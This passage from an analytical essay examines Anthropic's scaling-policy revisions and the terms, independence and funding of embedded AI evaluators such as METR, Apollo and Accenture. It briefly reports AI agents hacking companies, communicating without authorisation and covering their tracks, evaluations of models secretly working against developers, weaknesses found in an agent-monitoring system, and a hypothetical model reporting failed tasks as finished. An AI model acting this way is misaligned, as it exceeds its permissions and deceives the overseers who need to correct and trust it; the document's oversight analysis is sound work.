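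Anthropic gave specific reasons and admitted what had not worked, which helps outsiders judge whether the same thing will happen again. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, acknowledged that the company had misjudged how much support there would be for regulation and coordination by 2026. However, many critics had predicted from the start that competition would weaken such promises. A company has a weaker excuse for withdrawing a promise if it could have foreseen the obstacle when it made the promise. One commenter told Karnofsky that Anthropic could not treat the lack of political will as just bad luck, because its own leaders had publicly dismissed the idea of a pause.

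The remaining difficulty is who may approve a change. Between individuals, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This process restrains a careless executive, and Karnofsky says his revision took a year of hard work. But everyone involved is part of Anthropic's own governance, and its outside supporters have no vote. The trust also had problems. *Time* had reported that the trust would choose three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but Lovely found only four directors listed in May 2025.

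By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's page of past versions links to marked-up comparisons for the first three of those updates, so readers can find deletions without repeating Samin's work. The page lists no such comparison for version 3.0, perhaps because so little of the old text survived. Anthropic could also publish any proposal to weaken the policy 60 days before it takes effect and invite an outside evaluator to comment. Doing so in February 2026 would have caused Anthropic little difficulty, since by its own account no model then required a pause.

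## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic assesses its own models in the Risk Reports it publishes under its revised policy, and readers cannot inspect most of the evidence. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a partial remedy called embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a lab with access to its internal systems and people. It was the first step of a plan in an essay quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, where he urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman announced the same day that OpenAI would follow. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

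KJZZ reported that over the summer OpenAI's agents hacked into companies including Hugging Face, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic later defended embedded evaluation by comparing itself to a large bank, where regulators station examiners because the bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Clubic noted that Anthropic admitted the comparison was imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for the state and can demand to see the books, whereas an AI evaluator stays only as long as the company wants it there.

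Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reported. At the end of September, Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that listed independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. The accord did not specify how to carry out the evaluations, so the companies and evaluators had to negotiate the terms themselves.

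### What evaluators could do before the pledges

Labs had used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described such tests as a way to validate the company's safety claims, guard against blind spots and "foster trust". When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access, showed it the model's raw chain of thought and answered a questionnaire about the company's main safety claims. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff also required the right to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation, which gave the company considerable control over the published results. METR (2026) disclosed this condition at the top of the post, so readers knew about it, but not whether it had changed anything.

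METR had also been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and it published some unfavourable conclusions before it began working inside the company. In a review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because of its sample size, how Anthropic had framed the questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions unreliably.

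The investigation of the Hugging Face attack took outside evaluators further inside a company. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had planned to stay for two days, but they found gaps in the data. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that OpenAI made no redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted in the text. This is useful because readers learn whether anything important is missing without OpenAI having to reveal secrets.

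OpenAI's influence on that report went beyond redaction. METR and Redwood said they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and said this had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, but no contract can remove it while companies are free to choose whether to have evaluators at all.

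### Who decides what to publish

In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies had wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay.

The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors, a reasonable fear since METR works with several competing labs. According to one of these people, the parties had discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. But an employee who wanted to tell an evaluator about a problem would probably say less with a company observer in the room.

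Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the labs, told Reuters that the information a lab most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method might make a model much better at writing software but also make its reasoning harder to read. The lab would not want competitors to learn the method, but the evaluator would struggle to explain the danger without describing the method. The two could disagree in good faith about what the evaluator should write.

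Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

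Neither reply fully contradicts the story. Anthropic was describing its current talks, and a person familiar with them agreed that the talks had changed by 8 October. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but it had required that approval for METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol less than four months earlier. Either its policy had changed since June or it thought embedded evaluators should have more freedom than ordinary testers.

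More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September calling for evaluators to have independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

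### Three sets of terms

METR and Redwood had already tried a form of embedded evaluation at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, before the pledges. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that each organisation sent one researcher to examine the internal system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by company staff, and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses, as a METR researcher had in a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

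The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose whether it had. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, and they expected future evaluations to be more open. The exercise may have improved OpenAI's safeguards, but it gave outsiders very little with which to judge them.

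Anthropic's terms for METR were much more generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described a team of six with office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The team cannot see customer data or legally privileged material. It usually cannot see the models' architecture either, because METR may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

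Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) added that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. A company that required unreasonable redactions would therefore risk public criticism from the evaluator it had invited.

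For now METR is the only evaluator with these rights, which come with the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity charity SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says newer partners must first show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills.

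Extending trust gradually makes sense, and Mayer and colleagues would expect it, since people learn about each other's goodwill through experience. But Anthropic has said that outside evaluation requires expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish, and its lowest tier does not meet the last of these conditions. The company also decides which evaluators move up, so a newcomer hoping for promotion has a reason to keep its early reports mild.

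OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring system.
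- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needed, ITPro reported. According to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI may limit Apollo's access for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. METR will set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the run and access OpenAI has agreed to.

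| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | One researcher from each | Six | Six from Apollo, plus researchers from the other three |
| **Duration** | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Under way when Anthropic announced it on 15 October 2026 | Four months for Apollo; agreements signed on 16 November 2026 |
| **Access** | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, model architecture | Selected models, code, data, monitoring records and staff, according to the task |
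| **Permitted redactions** | Sensitive information | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information; in Apollo's case this includes evidence, but OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| **May evaluators disclose redactions?** | Not independently | Yes, and they may say whether the redactions were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
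| **Publication** | A broad summary on 22 October; the 61-page report went only to OpenAI | METR may publish on risks, incidents and practices without a veto | Two reports planned by Apollo; Goodfire also plans to publish findings |

OpenAI's terms improved between July and November. Apollo can tell readers about redactions, which METR and Redwood could not do after the pilot. It will also publish two full reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, one covering the incentives that training gives to models and the other covering testing, internal use and the chances of detection. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered all four organisations good choices but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

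### What Apollo may publish from a conversation

Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about information from OpenAI's employees. Apollo can talk to people on a list that OpenAI has approved in advance, and it can ask to talk to others. If someone who is not on the list approaches Apollo, it has to bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive.

Apollo also may not publish what people on the list tell it on their word alone. Suppose an engineer says that OpenAI switched off a monitoring tool for two days because it was slowing down a training run. Apollo can search the monitoring records for a two-day gap. If it finds one, it has established the fact independently and may report it, subject to OpenAI's right to redact confidential details.

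If the records are incomplete, Apollo can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, a statement confirming the fact. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo may publish the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said.

There are good reasons for a rule of this kind. Employees misremember things, pass on rumours and speak loosely, so an evaluator should look for better evidence before it publishes an accusation. Pace's article about Nonlinear would have contained fewer errors if he had checked more of what he heard against documents. A formal attestation also puts the company's statement on record, so a false one could cause OpenAI serious trouble later.

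The rule works less well for facts that nobody wrote down. If a manager ignored a warning or told a team to hurry, the only evidence may be what people remember, and OpenAI can keep the incident out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo is allowed to mention the refusal, which helps a little. But a company may refuse for innocent reasons, such as being unable to establish what happened, and readers will not know why it refused.

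The rule about unlisted employees seems harder to justify. An employee who notices something wrong but is not on the list cannot tell Apollo in confidence. OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says the company blamed him for talking too much to outside safety groups, so this rule is unlikely to reassure its remaining staff. Letting employees contact evaluators privately, while still requiring Apollo to corroborate anything it publishes, would address most of the concern about accuracy.

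### METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", the best example so far of what an evaluator can learn inside a lab and how much of it the public gets to see. The work had started on 12 August, before the September pledges, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was separate from the embedded evaluators promised in them. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, so the report is not a test of the narrower redaction rules announced in October.

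METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. If each generation of models helps build the next one faster, dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared safeguards. Outsiders cannot easily measure this speed-up, because most of the relevant research happens inside the labs and their best models may be unreleased.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal records and interviewing employees. According to the summary translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they saw measurements from different stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of its own acceleration, and its forecasts for future models. METR called this access unprecedented.

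Most of the METR staff who worked on the project concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about the figure and said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise them.

The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines scores from many tests. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, the index gains nearly as much in one year as it used to gain in two.

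Anthropic had reported a lower figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. An evaluator limited to released models would have missed them. Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support the view that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

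METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though again with much uncertainty. On a simple reading, if progress is twice as fast as before, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Employees told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and made few important contributions entirely on its own, although there were signs that this would soon change.

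The staff's own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that in informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

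METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of a serious one, but said it was not confident in its conclusion. Its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information.

The estimate also has weaknesses unrelated to secrecy. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at messier work. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later growth look impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated the models' practical effects.

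METR does not seem to have set out to reach this finding, which is one reason to take it seriously. Mowshowitz noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The result was also awkward for Amodei, who, while METR was still collecting its data, had called for the industry to slow down. It was probably less awkward for Anthropic commercially, because the company was about to sell shares to the public and investors may have been pleased to learn that its products were improving twice as fast.

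### The missing evidence

METR opened the report by saying that Anthropic had let it publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR included a table showing which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

METR wrote that the report did not achieve transparency about the evidence, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions this important. Much of the hidden material could support several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into an overall conclusion. Another group of experts with the same records might therefore have reached a different estimate. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more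 detailed figures for the acceleration.

McCandlish replied the same day, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made it harder for others to "check METR's work", but said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks.

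Both reasons are plausible, and outsiders cannot tell which accounts for more of the cuts. METR told readers more than Mintz did in its one-paragraph finding on Effective Ventures, including what it had investigated, how unsure it was and what kinds of evidence were missing. But readers still cannot examine METR's most worrying conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A second evaluator could read the full version in confidence and say publicly whether the conclusions follow, without revealing anything new to competitors.

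That day METR also published a review of what Anthropic had said about automated research in its August risk report. METR compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers of the public version could not have discovered this themselves. Ajeya Cotra of METR also wrote that, on her reading of the November assessment and Anthropic's RSP, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

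### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Several safety researchers said OpenAI's November agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack, where they might have seen staff discussions.

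Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak is in dispute with OpenAI, but he was its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, so he knows what outside evaluators need.

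OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It calls the agreements a first phase and expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for independent assessments but does not mention giving evaluators the same access as an employee.

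Mowshowitz thought the agreements might well satisfy the accord, and welcomed them because nobody had forced OpenAI to let these organisations in. But OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which he took as a sign that the company was retreating from it. The critics are right that the present terms fall short of employee-like access, since an employee does not normally need approval to talk to a colleague. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that a lab can offer considerably more. It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is approaching it in stages. The company could settle this by saying whether it still aims to provide employee-like access and when it expects to do so.

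## Whether the evaluators are independent

An evaluator could have full access to a lab and be free to publish its findings, yet still judge the lab too leniently because the evaluator's staff have friends there, its donors own shares in the lab, or it fears losing access. METR has faced much of the criticism about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI have let it see more than almost any other outsider.

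### METR's money and social ties

METR, then the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and some of her colleagues had worked at the labs they now evaluate.

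METR relies on donations. In August 2026 it reported raising $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from lab employees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier fundraising post on the EA Forum, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

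The present rule is based on where donors work and does not cover what they own. In mid-September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, alleged that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. According to *Forbes*, Moskovitz and his wife moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. The stake was at most 0.8% of the company and could have been worth more than $7 billion by May 2026. Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation.

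It is less clear whether any of this money reached METR. Habryka says METR mostly avoided this funder. METR also criticised Anthropic's February risk report, which counts against Bass's suggestion that METR's reviews are oddly favourable. But a foundation that holds billions of dollars of Anthropic shares can give away more if Anthropic does well, even if nobody profits personally. METR could address this concern by asking its large donors to declare their holdings in AI companies and publishing the answers.

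METR could probably now pay for much of the model use that labs give it for free, but donations cannot buy it access to unreleased models.

### Gyges's case against METR

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluation and named METR as a suitable evaluator. Four days later, SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic allows it.

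Gyges based the argument about closeness on METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, the Berkeley centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought the disclosure understated the problem. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by the same standard METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

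Gyges is probably right that METR would fail an accountant's test. This does not show that friendship has softened its findings, and in November METR contradicted Anthropic's public account of how fast its research was accelerating. But the accounting rules exist because readers cannot tell from a finished report what a less friendly auditor would have added. METR also refers only to "some" staff in its disclosure, so readers cannot tell whether the people on a particular evaluation have friends at the lab being evaluated. METR could disclose this for each evaluation without naming anyone.

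METR largely agrees about the shortage of staff. Barnes told Business Insider that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. A month after Gyges wrote, METR had six people working inside Anthropic.

The argument about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic can stop inviting METR at any time. METR has not claimed otherwise. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, written about its early pilots, METR said it had not meant to claim that it was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei, not METR, presented embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying a lab's promises.

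An evaluator that cannot give a company orders can still embarrass it by publishing, especially if the company has just sold shares to the public. Journalists would notice if Anthropic expelled METR after a harsh report, but they would be less likely to notice if Anthropic answered METR's questions more slowly or left it out of the next study. METR therefore has some power over Anthropic, but less than Anthropic implied by its comparison with bank examiners.

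Gyges also wrote that the proposal was suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. The evidence does not support this. No regulator was about to station examiners at Anthropic, and the terms it gave METR in October were the most generous any lab had offered.

### Accenture's contract

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff are to attack Anthropic's newest models in search of weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

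Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and it already had other business with Accenture. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture has also become the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), by the analyst firm Constellation Research.

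Accenture has two advantages over METR. It can assign hundreds of people to a project, and it has enough other clients to survive without Anthropic's fee. But it also sells Claude. If its evaluators found that Claude often reported failed tasks as finished, a frank report would alarm clients whose systems Accenture's consultants were building around Claude. The firm might still publish the report to protect its reputation, but the consultants would have a reason to hope for milder wording, whereas METR has no sales staff with that motive.

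Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in its announcement. It said that pooled or government money would be a better way to fund evaluators, but that neither source existed yet, so it was paying Accenture directly. It was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Pooled or government funding would replace only Anthropic's fee, and Accenture would still be selling Claude to its clients.

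The public letter that Geoffrey Hinton signed was published on the same day as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted labs to use only evaluators that no frontier lab owns or governs, that have no "other significant commercial business" with the labs, and that take no payment that depends on their findings. They did not object to labs paying for evaluations as such, so Anthropic's fee could meet their conditions, but its joint business group with Accenture is very hard to reconcile with them.

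Several signatories run non-profit evaluators that could compete with Accenture for this work, so they have an interest in a rule that excludes consulting firms. The rule is still sensible, because an evaluator that has another contract with the lab can lose that income by offending it, even when its evaluation fee is safe.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, including METR and Transluce. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance. The letter gave the group's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of the terms evaluators and labs should adopt. METR used AEF-1 for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

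AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and ends in a checklist for the evaluator to complete. Its main rules on independence are these:

- **Ownership and funding:** the lab whose system is under evaluation may not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. If a competing lab owns part of the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose the stake.
- **Employment:** the evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for that lab or a direct competitor.
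- **Disclosure:** the evaluator must clearly disclose any potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised both the Forum and its standard, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that many of the Forum's members belong to one network, tied to the AI industry and to effective altruist funders. For instance, Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, had been a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the standards organisation Guidelight, had worked for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Five days after his first post, he published a second about the standard's loopholes.

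### Testing AEF-1 on real evaluations

The most convincing objection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is that the checklist's question about employment covers only jobs that people hold at the time. During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman knew about the talks because METR had disclosed them separately, which the checklist did not require. Another evaluator could follow the checklist and keep such talks secret. Disclosure also does not remove the temptation to please a future employer, and METR could have taken that person off the project.

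Bak-Coleman found similar gaps in the disclosure of past work. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, whose AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the published safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Neither man seems to have hidden his history, since Bak-Coleman found it on their websites. Bak-Coleman also offers no evidence that these ties affected the results. Scientific journals nevertheless expect authors to declare them. At the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the declaration covers the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily add a similar period.

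AEF-1 is also lenient about an evaluator's ties to a lab's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI appointed Goodfire to study its models during training. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the work to continue. Anthropic could gain from a harsh report about OpenAI, or from learning what Goodfire sees there, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for their treatment guidelines. Someone with ties to the manufacturer of a rival drug may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.

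Bak-Coleman used an invented case to illustrate conflicts of interest arising from family ties and donors' stakes. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the group. The sister then offers her brother a well-paid job while he is evaluating her company. In Bak-Coleman's reading, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

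AEF-1's general rule would still require the brother to disclose them, but he would have to be honest and recognise them as conflicts. The specific questions matter because people tend to answer what they are asked. If a report does not mention a donor's shares, readers cannot tell whether the donor has none or nobody checked. The case of the father also matters in practice because it is close to what Bass alleged about Moskovitz and METR.

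A checklist helps least with evaluators' fear of losing access, which is close to the worry METR and Redwood admitted to over their Hugging Face report. The letter's signatories wanted protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue even if a lab was displeased. But a lab can easily retaliate without appearing to, by saying it has chosen a different specialist for its next model.

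Bak-Coleman shows that evaluators had ties to the labs, but not that those ties changed a finding, so he overstates his case when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". His complaint that AEF-1 ignores decades of work on conflicts of interest in medicine is fairer, since almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI and about a third are to the Forum's own members or authors. The Forum did not present the standard as finished, and the letter acknowledged that evaluators would need far more than AEF-1 to be effective.

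### Remedies and the shortage of people

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed stricter safeguards in January. Auditors would disclose all their financial relationships, and standard contracts would stop labs from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait for a "cooling-off" period before moving between a lab and an auditor. A new body would supervise the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises American accounting firms, and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they were proposing rules for their own employers.

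Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, began by asking who controls an evaluation. They pointed out in November that a lab sets the terms whether it hires an evaluator or only gives one access. They therefore wanted to separate the people who pay from the people who evaluate, and to have an outside body decide which organisations qualify. They warned of capture by the industry and capture by an ideology. Bak-Coleman's complaint about effective altruist money concerns ideological capture, which a ban on payments from labs would not prevent.

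Few people can do the work that all these proposals require, and the labs value the same people and pay far more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) noted that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in related subjects. Dean Ball, one of Brundage's co-authors, joined OpenAI within about six months of the paper's publication. He had not been auditing OpenAI, so a cooling-off rule for auditors would not have applied to him, but his move shows how quickly a lab can recruit an outside expert.

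Financial disclosure, which Brundage and colleagues asked for, is the easiest reform to justify because it would exclude nobody. A rule against evaluators owning shares in any lab would be stronger and would still exclude few people. Barnes, for example, sold her OpenAI equity and continued to run METR. Former staff of a private company may have to wait for a chance to sell their shares, but they could evaluate something else in the meantime.

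Cooling-off periods would be more disruptive. If an evaluator had 20 researchers and 12 of them had left frontier labs in the past two years, four from each of three labs, a two-year ban on recent lab staff would leave it with eight. If researchers were only barred from evaluating their former employer, 16 would be available for each of the three labs. The narrower rule seems better for now, provided that nobody still owns shares in a competitor of the lab being evaluated. A ban on moving from an evaluator to a lab would be harder to operate, because researchers might avoid evaluation work if it closed off better-paid jobs. A promise not to discuss jobs with a lab while evaluating it would address the conflict in METR's November report with much less disruption.

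Under pooled funding, labs would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the evaluators. A lab could no longer punish an evaluator by withholding the next fee. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian described the lack of a workable business model as a central problem for evaluators. METR's experience suggests that money alone will not solve the shortage of researchers, though. Barnes wrote in her earlier fundraising post that a lack of money was limiting METR's hiring, but after raising $71 million she still could not find enough researchers. A fund might help more in the long run by paying for training, since people are more likely to prepare for a career that will last. It would also need managers, and the field is so small that many of the qualified candidates would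 know the people applying for money.

### Licensing by states

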